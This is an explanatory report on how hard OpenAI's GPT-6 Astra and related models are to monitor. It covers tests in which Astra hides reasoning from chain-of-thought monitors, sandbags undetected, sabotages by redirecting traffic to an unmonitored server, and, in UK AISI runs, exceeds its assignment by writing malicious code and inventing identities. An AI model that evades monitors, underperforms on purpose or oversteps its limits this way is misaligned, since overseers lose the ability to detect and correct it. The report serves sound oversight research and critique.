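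OpenAI also ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning, for example to make the model sound more confident. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to this grading than the training of any affected model had, and the amounts tested did not produce the changes OpenAI was looking for. It concluded that the accident was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability.

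Redwood Research, which saw a draft before publication, mostly agreed. It judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. It mainly worried that these tests could miss a rare but important change.

Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or 15 in every million trajectories across the whole run, and that the grader marked it down only in those. The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire while writing everything else as before, and its monitorability score would not change. Comparing the graders would not detect this either, because two graders with different instructions might disagree in a few percent of cases anyway.

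Whether so little pressure could matter depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI considers commercially sensitive. Redwood Research guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning had swayed the grader in 1% of affected trajectories, the pressure would have applied to about 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI's experiments are reassuring about the traits they measured, but a model may learn to stop mentioning bad intentions at a different rate than it learns to sound confident.

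Redwood Research estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had suppressed signs of power-seeking or similar problems. Even if it had, Redwood Research expected the chain of thought to reveal most attempts to do real damage. The greater loss would be evidence about the model's motives, which could matter for later models trained partly on its outputs. It also thought that training on older models' outputs, or pressure on answers that spills over into the reasoning, could easily have harmed monitorability more than this accident.

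The review improved the disclosure by leading OpenAI to answer the most important questions Redwood Research had raised, but it was not an independent investigation of the training data. OpenAI's staff said they thought the hidden power-seeking scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood Research found the case reasonable for a reader who trusts OpenAI but unconvincing for one who suspects the company of cherry-picking evidence.

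### What the promises left open

These commitments required OpenAI to measure and publish results and to keep graders away from the model's reasoning, but they didn't specify what it should do about a bad result. When Sol's controllability rose, OpenAI could publish the figure and release the model without breaking them. OpenAI also chose which tests to retire, which length of reasoning to quote, and whether a lower score reflected a fault in the test. It explained many of these choices, but readers couldn't have known in advance which score would delay a release, because OpenAI didn't promise a limit until it released Astra.

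OpenAI came to rely more on monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, it announced that it was expanding chain-of-thought monitoring and had determined that Astra models might have Critical cyber capabilities. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which it had said it expected to update before any of its models reached Critical. By November, OpenAI was saying in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that effective monitoring depends on monitorability, which it evaluates both during training and before deployment.

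## GPT-6 Astra: what the tests found

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it reported that the model's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models. Astra also had far more control over its reasoning than its predecessors did, and it could evade some of OpenAI's monitors when evaluators told it to.

These findings come from two kinds of test. Under ordinary conditions, evaluators give Astra a task and do nothing to discourage it from writing down its reasoning, so the results measure how much it reveals by default. Under adversarial conditions, they usually tell Astra to misbehave and to hide this from a monitor, so the results measure an ability that Astra might never use without being told to. Astra's monitorability also fell under ordinary conditions, although OpenAI stressed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the evidence of evasion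 came largely from adversarial tests.

### Less reasoning to read

OpenAI ran the ordinary tests with the suite Guan and colleagues developed, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. A CoT-only monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. An action-only monitor did better on Astra. A full-context monitor did significantly worse on Astra at most lengths.

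The full-context result matters most in practice because OpenAI's production monitors also have access to both the reasoning and the actions. This score fell even though Astra's actions became more revealing. Reasoning generally gives monitors in this suite much more information than actions do, so more revealing actions need not make up for less revealing reasoning. The choice of monitor may also have favoured Sol slightly, if text in a model's own style is easier for it to interpret.

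OpenAI attributes most of the decline in CoT monitorability to shorter chains of thought, which often leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty chains of thought more often. At medium reasoning effort, it wrote much less than Sol and scored lower in almost every environment.

When the two models' chains of thought are equally long, the result varies between environments:

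| Environment | Short reasoning (empty ones excluded) | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions with missing evidence | No worse than Sol | Little or no gap |
| ShadeArena (a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one) | Slightly worse | Little or no gap |
| Impossible coding tasks | Worse | Little or no gap |
| Health questions with a patient's opinion | Worse | Worse |
| Destructive actions | Worse | Worse |

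On the impossible coding tasks, most of the gap at short lengths came from where the monitor set the boundary between cheating and acceptable code. Astra's wording contributed a little, because it often described a workaround as normal code organisation, while Sol more openly called it a way round the constraint. OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning, but not proof of deliberate concealment.

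The last two rows are more worrying because extra text does not solve the problem. When a patient suggests a diagnosis, for example, Astra becomes more likely to choose it, but its chain of thought gives a rationale that looks independent of the suggestion. GPT-5.5 had a similar weakness. Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's influence more often than Sol's did, even though its reasoning has become less informative about this kind of influence.

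That change in the answers was a real improvement, and OpenAI found another in a science test called GPQA Encoded. Other gains in the action-only scores are less encouraging. In ShadeArena, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them less skilfully. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was less inclined to hide them, so this gain could disappear if a later model hides them better. Astra scored higher on the consent test and the impossible coding tasks mostly because the monitor misjudged Sol.

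In *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, Thezvi argues instead that monitorability fell only where a model would have an incentive to hide its reasoning: on destructive actions, ShadeArena and health questions, where some useful thoughts could look legally or ethically dubious. Comparing chains of thought of equal length cannot settle whether he is right, because if Astra wrote less precisely when it had something to hide, the comparison would mask much of the effect.

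Another possible explanation, an innocent one, is that Astra needs little written reasoning for those tasks. thezvi himself notes that the decline depended partly on whether a task required any. Evaluators could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether Astra writes less on harmful tasks than on harmless ones of equal difficulty.

### From 1.7% to 60.9%

In March 2026, OpenAI concluded from its first CoT-Control results that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that point. Six months later, Astra followed the instruction about its reasoning in 60.9% of cases when its chains of thought were 750 to 1,250 tokens long. At that length, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored only 1.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. The 1.3% that OpenAI reported for Sol in June was for chains of thought about 5,000 tokens long, which are harder to control.

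Astra's increase appeared in all three sets of questions and for all eight types of instruction that OpenAI reported. OpenAI left out the software and tool-use tasks this time, but said that results on the questions closely tracked those on the full suite.

Two examples show different kinds of control. In one, evaluators asked a physics question and told the models to alternate between upper and lower case throughout their reasoning. GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain of thought debating whether to obey, and Sol stopped writing prose but still broke the rule. Astra did the whole calculation in alternating case. In the other, evaluators asked a trivia question about an American official and told the models to think about anything else. The two older models discussed the question anyway, but Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

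In the first example, Astra controlled the form of its text, but a monitor could still read the calculation. The second is closer to what overseers fear because the text contained nothing about the task, but the trivia question only required Astra to remember a fact. Neither example shows Astra doing difficult reasoning while writing about something else.

These figures may understate the change when chains of thought are compared at equal length. According to Thezvi's post, Astra can compress its reasoning, so 1,000 tokens from Astra may represent more work than 1,000 tokens from Sol. Astra also writes less at a given effort setting, and shorter chains of thought are easier to control.

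OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra that it released on September 22. It used the same types of data and training for both models. GPT-6 Sol scored 23.2% in the same range of lengths, much nearer to GPT-5.6 Sol than to Astra, so high controllability is not common to the whole GPT-6 family. GPT-6 Sol also did not improve on every type of instruction. When given the trivia question, it kept reasoning about the answer and then wrote that it was breaking the rule.

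### When Astra knows about the monitor

Controllability tests use harmless instructions, so OpenAI also tested whether Astra could misbehave without a monitor detecting it. For one of these experiments, OpenAI added a honeypot to ExploitGym, a benchmark of difficult hacking problems. The honeypot was a vulnerable system outside the assigned task, planted to see whether a model would attack it. Astra had shown little inclination to do so, so the evaluators instructed it to attack and measured how many of its successful attacks were caught by a monitor that read only its chain of thought.

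The monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught every attack when the evaluators did not tell Astra about it. When they told Astra about the monitor but did not ask it to evade it, recall fell substantially and Astra wrote much less. Recall fell further when they told Astra to hide what it was doing. A full-context monitor caught every attack, probably because the actions were so incriminating.

Astra attacked because evaluators told it to, but nobody told it to reveal less in the second condition. This is the clearest evidence in the system card of a tendency to evade monitoring, and OpenAI did not see the same behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluators had told Astra about a monitor, whereas Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* describes the finding as a change in Astra's notes when it knew someone was grading it. A response to a monitor is more worrying for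 oversight, since monitors also run outside tests.

The result is strong evidence, according to thezvi, that Astra knows when it is doing something people would object to. He adds that Astra is normally aware of being monitored, and he expects later models to assume that someone is always reading. If he is right, tests that never mention a monitor overstate how much these models will reveal in use.

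Other results suggest the tendency has limits. The message in the honeypot test also told Astra that the monitor could not see its actions, whereas OpenAI's production monitors can. In a separate test of sandbagging, telling Astra only that its reasoning was under observation barely changed how often a monitor caught it. GPT-6 Sol showed neither a tendency nor an ability to evade the monitor in the honeypot test, and OpenAI thinks this is probably because of its lower controllability.

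Astra's tendencies are hard to judge from tests because it often identifies that it may be in one. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a very high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, partly because it had only three days to test the model. The same doubt applies to monitorability, since Astra may write its reasoning differently when it identifies a possible test.

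### Sandbagging that monitors miss

OpenAI's most serious result on evasion concerns sandbagging. Its evaluators used 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge from the WMDP dataset and 50 coding tasks from an internal benchmark. They told the models to underperform and, in one condition, to avoid detection as well. On WMDP, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. The evaluators then checked how often a monitor had noticed the sandbagging on questions that a model had answered correctly under normal instructions but incorrectly when sandbagging.

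They used a CoT-only monitor that looked specifically for sandbagging, and the first layer of OpenAI's production system, which saw the full record of what Astra did except the instruction to sandbag. The monitors caught the following shares of Astra's sandbagging:

| Monitor | Instruction to Astra | Dangerous-knowledge questions | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT-only | Sandbag and avoid detection | Below 11% | 0% |
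| Production, first layer | Sandbag | Close to 0% | Below 50% |
| Production, first layer | Sandbag and avoid detection | Close to 0% | 2.1% |

The production monitor also missed nearly all of Sol's sandbagging on the dangerous-knowledge questions, so this weakness predates Astra. But the specialised CoT-only monitor caught nearly 100% of it, even when evaluators had told Sol to avoid detection. For Astra, OpenAI no longer had a detector that worked in this test. The two models can't be compared on the coding tasks, because Sol did not sandbag on them even when told to.

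OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably." This limits how far readers can trust the rest of the system card. For example, OpenAI judged that Astra fell below the High threshold for AI self-improvement and the Critical threshold for biological and chemical risk. These judgements rest largely on capability tests, and low scores are less reassuring if Astra could have underperformed on purpose without being caught.

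The experiment does not show that Astra has ever sandbagged without being told to. OpenAI's Marcus Williams wrote that it feels as if Astra sometimes does, but OpenAI published no rate for it. Thezvi notes that evaluators might still detect sandbagging by checking whether a model's results are consistent. A model that fails an easy task after passing several harder ones of the same kind would look suspicious, even if its reasoning showed no sign of sandbagging. Producing a believable pattern across many tests is much harder than lowering one score.

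### Sabotage under full observation

Monitors that also saw Astra's actions did much better against open sabotage. For its main test, OpenAI restored parts of its employees' real coding sessions in an isolated environment, with working imitations of its internal services. Evaluators asked Astra to do the original coding task and a secret one, such as disabling monitoring, moving protected model weights or deploying an unapproved model. Some versions included step-by-step instructions for the secret task, while in others Astra had to work out the steps itself.

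Astra was substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading a monitor given only the chain of thought, particularly with step-by-step instructions and at low reasoning effort. Its success rate was close to zero against a monitor designed for this environment and given the full context. However, OpenAI published one case in which Astra completed the sabotage and a monitor of this kind failed to flag it.

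The near-zero rate is reassuring, but it comes from a monitor that OpenAI set to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. A company could not easily use such a monitor on all its traffic, because reviewers would have too many harmless cases to read. OpenAI's production system instead ranks alerts by priority and pages the security team only for the highest. Astra sometimes avoided the highest priority but, according to thezvi, was less successful at avoiding the next one down. Some sabotage might therefore trigger an alert that nobody reviews immediately.

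A second test gave similar results. It combined 40 coding tasks with 10 deliberately flawed sandboxes, and evaluators told Astra to escape the sandbox and disable a test monitor outside it. Astra could evade the CoT-only monitor even without guidance, but did so less often at higher reasoning effort, apparently because it sometimes mentioned the secret task by mistake. It never evaded the full-context monitor.

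Monitors can look for evidence of open sabotage in a model's actions, but for sandbagging they have little evidence except the chain of thought. Astra can now keep such evidence out of its chain of thought when told to.

### No evidence of hidden codes

A model might also disguise its written reasoning through steganography, which means hiding a message inside text that appears to be about something else. If a model could reason at length this way, a monitor would see an ordinary chain of thought while the model worked out a complicated harmful plan.

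OpenAI tested for this by giving Astra a software task and a secret mathematics problem. Astra had to solve the problem and hide the numerical answer in its code without a monitor noticing. The evaluators chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it would need written reasoning. Astra solved some problems that GPT-5.6 Sol could usually solve on their own but almost always failed in this setting. But neither model solved a problem without being detected. A full-context monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics always found it.

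From this, OpenAI concluded that Astra probably cannot carry out complex harmful reasoning in coded form, and that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to misbehaviour that requires no chain of thought. The first conclusion is reasonable, although the monitor was told what kind of secret to look for. Thezvi also considers mathematics especially hard to do without visible working, so the test is mainly evidence that Astra lacks strong, consistent steganographic skill.

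His objection to the second conclusion is stronger. A task may require written reasoning without requiring any incriminating reasoning. He compares Astra to a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read his notebook, so he keeps his plot out of it but still uses it for train times. A model could likewise write out its reasoning for the legitimate part of a task and leave out only the decision to misuse the result. The mathematics test does not cover this possibility, because the secret reasoning in that test had nothing to do with the assigned work.

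Independent researchers report in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* that Astra, without a chain of thought, scored within five percentage points of GPT-5.5 on each of four steganography benchmarks. That fits OpenAI's finding that Astra has made no breakthrough in hidden codes. However, both models scored between 63% and 94%, so they already had considerable skill at the short tasks in these benchmarks.

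### What the UK AI Security Institute found

UK AISI separately tested Astra before its release to estimate the length of mathematics problems it could solve without a chain of thought. Astra's 50% time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI saw the same kind of change when it prevented Astra from reasoning. Astra could do far more than earlier models, even on tasks where it had to give a number immediately and so could not reason in its answer or in tool calls. When a model acts without reasoning, monitors can examine only its actions. OpenAI said it had no current plans to let users turn reasoning off completely.

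The size of the increase is uncertain, partly because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, as UK AISI warned. Thezvi would have expected a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes from the growth in Astra's general capabilities. The independent estimate, which covers many other kinds of task, is between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely between 15 and 40 minutes. This range is broadly consistent with UK AISI's figure, but it depends on the imaginary long tasks added for the estimate.

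In an appendix, the independent researchers also report a much lower median horizon for Astra of 2 to 3 minutes, across the 16 benchmarks that gave usable individual estimates. This is about the same as the overall estimate of 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, but it understates Astra's progress because it leaves out the benchmarks where Astra scored too high for a meaningful estimate.

Astra's gains over GPT-5.5 without a chain of thought varied widely by benchmark. Accuracy was 100% on causal reasoning, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5, and 77% on competition mathematics, compared with 39%, but only 24% on crosswords, compared with 14%. On open-ended questions about strategic scheming, Astra scored 85% and GPT-5.5 scored 36%, though a model can do some reasoning in the longer answers to such questions. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports similarly mixed results on questions that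 require a model to combine several facts in sequence, such as finding the birthplace of the person who succeeded the founder of a company. On selected questions that Sol answered badly without a chain of thought, Astra did well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest.

UK AISI also measured controllability and found that Astra followed the constraint on its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. These figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's 60.9% and 16.1%, but both sets show a large increase from Sol to Astra. UK AISI agreed with OpenAI that control falls considerably when the reasoning is longer.

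UK AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of Sol or GPT-5.5, with more unclear phrases. It expected some of these phrases, but not all, to make sense with the right context, such as how OpenAI classifies cyber requests. It based this assessment on single exchanges. Preliminary evidence suggested that Astra's reasoning may become less legible in the later steps of a long task, which would matter most for monitoring agents.

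The version of Astra available through OpenAI's API did not consistently give outside users summaries of the model's reasoning. On long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. UK AISI intended to rely on such summaries in its cyber evaluations. If the gaps continued after release, an outside monitor would often have no reasoning to read, even when Astra had written a lot of it.

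From these results, UK AISI concluded that Astra has capabilities that could let it evade monitoring. UK AISI did not test whether Astra does so, and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was too early to tell whether the findings marked a trend for future models. UK AISI had little time for testing and could not complete its evaluations of Astra as an agent. The system card therefore contains only OpenAI's own measurements of whether Astra can get sabotage or sandbagging past a monitor.

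## GPT-6 Astra: the decision to release and the promised limit

OpenAI knew about the fall in monitorability when it released GPT-6 Astra. It went ahead because it judged the model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, or more likely to act as people intend and stay within the bounds they set. OpenAI wrote in the system card that its alignment tests made it "confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". It also promised not to let monitoring get worse beyond a limit, but did not specify the limit.

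### The argument for release

OpenAI did not lay out its reasoning as a formal argument. Its system card and shorter safety overview suggest four premises:

1. Alignment is the main protection against a model's own misbehaviour, and monitoring is an added layer.
2. Astra respects safety and security boundaries better than GPT-5.6 Sol.
3. The monitors OpenAI uses in practice see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning.
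4. Astra evaded monitors largely when evaluators told it to, and apparently only on tasks that need little written reasoning.

From these, OpenAI concluded that it could release Astra with broad monitoring even though the model had become harder to monitor.

OpenAI calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and says in the system card that there is no substitute for it. Monitoring lets the company see what its models do and gives it a chance to stop some misbehaviour, but a well-aligned model would rarely do anything that a monitor needed to catch.

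In November, OpenAI explained that it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, because it cannot yet count on a new model's alignment. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model gains wider access. This approach is reasonable, but it means that a release depends on the evidence OpenAI has already gathered about the model's alignment. For Astra, part of that evidence came from monitors that read the chain of thought.

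### What Astra did when something stood in its way

Much of the evidence for better alignment comes from tests that score what a model does, whatever it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI reports these rates of bad behaviour:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying or bypassing a command that a safety reviewer had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Looking for a way round an access restriction or similar warning | 64% | 19% |
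| Attacking a honeypot outside the assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions planted on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causing a misaligned outcome in realistic office work | 8.0% | 3.0% |

In the office tests, the models had instructions on when to ask for the user's approval. Without those instructions, the rates were 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra.

OpenAI built the tests with blocked commands and warnings after it had finished training Astra, so the model cannot have learned to pass those tests. OpenAI also says it built no training tasks to imitate the honeypot test, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Apollo Research also found a large difference between Astra and Sol. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol.

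UK AISI got less favourable results when it gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated setting where internet access appeared to be on by accident. In some runs, Astra targeted open-source software projects unrelated to the assignment, writing malicious code for them and inventing identities to win the developers' trust. This kind of behaviour occurred in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered in its reasoning what the assignment allowed and then went beyond it.

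The setting was simulated, and Astra also frequently considered that it might be, so UK AISI could not tell whether the model would do the same to real targets. The system card gives no figure for Sol on this test, so its account cannot support the claim that Astra behaves better than Sol. The test does show that Astra's zeros on other tests come from a narrow set of situations.

### Safeguards inside and outside the company

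Before OpenAI made Astra widely available to its staff as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI also encrypted the stored versions of the model, isolated it more strictly, and paused any work with it that did not meet the new requirements.

OpenAI now monitors all internal use of Astra with tools, including training and evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how the monitoring system worked in August. Classifiers inspect the model's activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of noticing a problem. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff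 are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Under those targets, an agent could keep working for up to an hour after the system first detected a problem. This fits OpenAI's view of monitoring as mainly a source of visibility, but if the agent could do serious damage in minutes, OpenAI would need the model's alignment or its sandbox to prevent it.

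The classifiers work on activations, the numbers computed inside the network, so the system does not depend entirely on written reasoning. But the system card lists activation monitoring among the alternatives to CoT monitoring that OpenAI is investigating, which suggests that OpenAI does not yet regard these classifiers as a replacement.

When OpenAI released Astra, it extended similar monitoring to outside customers whenever the model uses tools. It said this required significant computing power. OpenAI therefore released Astra with more monitoring than earlier models had, although each chain of thought gave the monitors less information.

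### What half as many flags could mean

One of the most prominent figures in OpenAI's case comes from a simulated deployment. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra and Sol each write a new ending. A language model imitated the software tools' responses, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

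Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Severity 3 covers actions that a user would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. In another, Astra altered a safeguard that allowed only code from the main branch into production, so that other code could get through.

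Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. If the flags are treated as independent counts, the 95% range for the fall runs from about 30% to 69%. But a flag appears only if the model misbehaves and the monitor notices. Leaving false alarms aside,

flags = actual cases × recall

OpenAI gives no recall figure for either model in this comparison. The recall figures in the following table are hypothetical, and show how many actual cases the published flags would imply:

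| Hypothetical recall for Sol | Hypothetical recall for Astra | Implied cases, Sol | Implied cases, Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 91 | 43 | −53% |
| 80% | 60% | 91 | 57 | −38% |
| 80% | 40% | 91 | 85 | −7% |
| 80% | 30% | 91 | 113 | +24% |

If the monitor's recall stayed the same, Astra misbehaved about half as often as Sol. If recall also halved for Astra, the two models misbehaved at nearly the same rate, and the monitor missed a larger share of Astra's misbehavior. The starting figure of 80% does not affect the comparison, because Astra's true rate is lower than Sol's as long as the monitor's recall for Astra is more than 47% of its recall for Sol.

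Specialised monitors with full context caught nearly all of Astra's open sabotage, even when evaluators had told it to hide what it was doing. This suggests that recall did not halve for open misbehaviour. Many severity 3 actions, such as deleting data or switching off monitoring, leave similar evidence in the tool calls, so Astra probably did take fewer such actions than Sol.

The improvement may still be smaller than 53%. Astra's full-context score fell on the ordinary monitorability tests, although that score also reflects false alarms, so it does not measure recall directly. OpenAI also says it determined misalignment in the simulated deployment "by judging the model's chain of thought". If the monitor relied mainly on the reasoning, the results for CoT-only monitors are more relevant, and those fell even for destructive actions.

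Flags for deception and concealed uncertainty became less common, which could mean that Astra was more honest or that it wrote less about what it was hiding. Flags for sending data where it should not go also became less common, and those are easier to verify from actions. However, flags for searching for credentials, which actions also reveal, became more common. These changes therefore do not settle the matter.

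OpenAI could answer most of this by planting the same known cases of severity 3 misbehaviour in both models' transcripts, keeping each model's usual amount of reasoning, and publishing how many the monitor caught for each model. It could also have people label a random sample of unflagged runs, but with rates near one in a thousand, they would have to read many of them.

### The critics' case

Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI uses Astra's chain of thought as evidence of alignment while reporting that the chain of thought has become less informative. The flag comparison is one example. Another is OpenAI's count of how often the models speculated about contacting other agents, which it made because its agents had cooperated during the Hugging Face attack. Sol did so in 43% of runs on the honeypot test and Astra in under 4%. Astra may have considered the idea less often or just written about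 it less often.

Mowshowitz does not extend this objection to results that depend only on behaviour, though he doubts some of them for other reasons. Such results can mislead because a model may behave well when it recognises a test, so evaluators look for signs of this recognition in its reasoning. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed such signs in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown them, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol.

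That check was useful, but it could not exclude runs in which Astra recognised the test without writing that it had. OpenAI also had a model compare each simulated run with the original and guess which was real. The model picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The simulation was therefore fairly convincing, at least to that model, and this result does not depend on whether Astra wrote down what it noticed.

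Mowshowitz also rejects the reassurance that evasion is largely limited to tasks that need no chain of thought, because written notes can help a harmful project without revealing its purpose. This might look like the one published case in which Astra's sabotage got past a specialised full-context monitor. Astra redirected requests for a model to an unmonitored server while it continued genuine benchmark work. It described the change as an isolated test that left normal routing alone, and the monitor did not rate this as suspicious enough to flag. Astra did not need to write in coded language because the work had a plausible innocent purpose.

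The honeypot test gives another reason to doubt OpenAI's reassurance. Breaking into the honeypot takes substantial effort, comparable to some of the easier problems in the benchmark. Yet when Astra had information about the monitor, some of its successful attacks at the highest reasoning efforts contained only tool calls and no chain of thought. The tasks Astra can do without written reasoning therefore include at least some real hacking. A monitor that sees the tool calls can catch such an attack, but the phrase "lower reasoning tasks" in OpenAI's overview makes these tasks sound more harmless than they are.

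Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on these subjects, went further and accused OpenAI of destroying the only meaningful safety assurance available to stay competitive. He assumes that OpenAI chose to give up monitorability. OpenAI says it was still investigating why controllability had risen, and the public evidence does not show that it knowingly gave up monitorability to stay competitive. But it did choose to release the model after it had the results.

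### OpenAI's replies and corrections

OpenAI's main reply is that its monitors in practice use more than the chain of thought. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, lead author of the 2025 joint paper, acknowledged that the trend was concerning but said that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions still worked reliably. His claim fairly describes the results on open sabotage but not those on sandbagging, which the first layer of OpenAI's production system mostly missed.

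OpenAI also replies that Astra evaded monitors mostly when instructed to. A company could reasonably release a model that is able to deceive if it had strong evidence that the model would not, since an unused ability does no harm. But Astra also wrote less when evaluators only told it about a monitor, and tests are weaker evidence of what it would do unprompted if it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI's reply therefore supports the release only as far as the company can measure Astra's tendency to use the ability.

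On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the system card. It explained which tests it had built after training and how the honeypot test related to the Hugging Face incident. It added that finding no failures in a test does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere, and that readers should consider the results together with the remaining failures, Astra's awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring.

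The revision also covered what OpenAI calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI now stresses that it measures only the metagaming a model writes in its chain of thought. To reduce confusion, it removed a chart comparing its measures. It also added examples of the reasoning and adopted the narrower term "oversight gaming" for cases in which a model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of a test result.

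With these changes, OpenAI concedes part of the critics' point, since a count of written thoughts can fall when a model writes less. It did not revise its conclusion that Astra was safe to release. The added cautions are easy to miss. The system card's opening summary mentions that test awareness limits the alignment results, but the separate safety overview presents the halved number of flags without that qualification.

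### "Beyond a limit"

In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has a new way to show that good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training. It planned to share more about its approach "in the coming months".

The promised limit goes further than OpenAI's earlier commitments to measure and publish, but it is still too vague for an outsider to predict what OpenAI would do. It contains no number or date, and OpenAI does not say whether going past the limit would stop a training run, a release or only some uses of a model.

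OpenAI would also have to choose what to measure. From Sol to Astra, the CoT-only and full-context scores fell while the action-only score rose, so a model could breach a limit based on one score and meet a limit based on another. The promise refers only to "monitoring" in general, and OpenAI writes that it could maintain monitorability by other means, including activation monitoring and "confessions", in which a model reports its own misbehaviour. OpenAI could therefore keep the promise even if the chain of thought became nearly useless, provided that other methods compensated. Because the promise concerns further degradation, it also appears to allow the decline that had already occurred with Astra.

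The exception is reasonable because companies read the chain of thought to find out whether a model is safe. If researchers could establish this more directly, there would be little point in holding back a model because its reasoning was hard to read. But OpenAI does not say how strong the new evidence must be or who would judge it. If the exception is interpreted loosely, another set of behavioural tests like those OpenAI built for Astra might qualify, and the limit might never prevent a release. A stricter version could require that the new method work without the chain of thought and first be shown to work on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

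A usable limit could be simple. For example, OpenAI could commit to releasing a model only if its production monitor caught at least 95% of planted severity 3 cases and flagged no more than one in 1,000 harmless runs, though these numbers are only illustrative. The cases and the monitor would have to stay the same from model to model, and each model would have to reason as much as it does in ordinary use. Sandbagging would need its own minimum catch rate, because a good average could otherwise hide a kind of misbehaviour that the monitor almost never catches.

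OpenAI's own forecast makes the missing number more important. The company wrote that if later generations showed similar declines, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. If that is right, a limit would start to matter within a few releases.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI returned to the question of evidence on September 28 in a post titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposes that developers should have to justify continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run by first producing structured safety documentation. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

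Several measures in OpenAI's guidelines would protect readable reasoning or make monitoring more useful. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see the chain of thought. It also wants a live monitor with high recall that can alert someone on call and automatically pause a training run, as well as records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. OpenAI recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and set specific thresholds that block further progress.

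A blocking threshold for test recognition is close to what the promised limit would need. It could backfire if developers measured recognition only from the chain of thought, because a model that stopped writing about tests would pass. Also setting a threshold for monitorability would help guard against this. The Indian Express does not report a monitorability threshold or a figure for what counts as high recall.

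The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning training, not internal or external deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system in a given context. By that standard, OpenAI's proposal leaves out the decision the company had just made to release Astra. A safety case for a release would have to state how much its argument depends on monitors, give the monitors' recall for each important kind of misbehaviour, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable when they fail.

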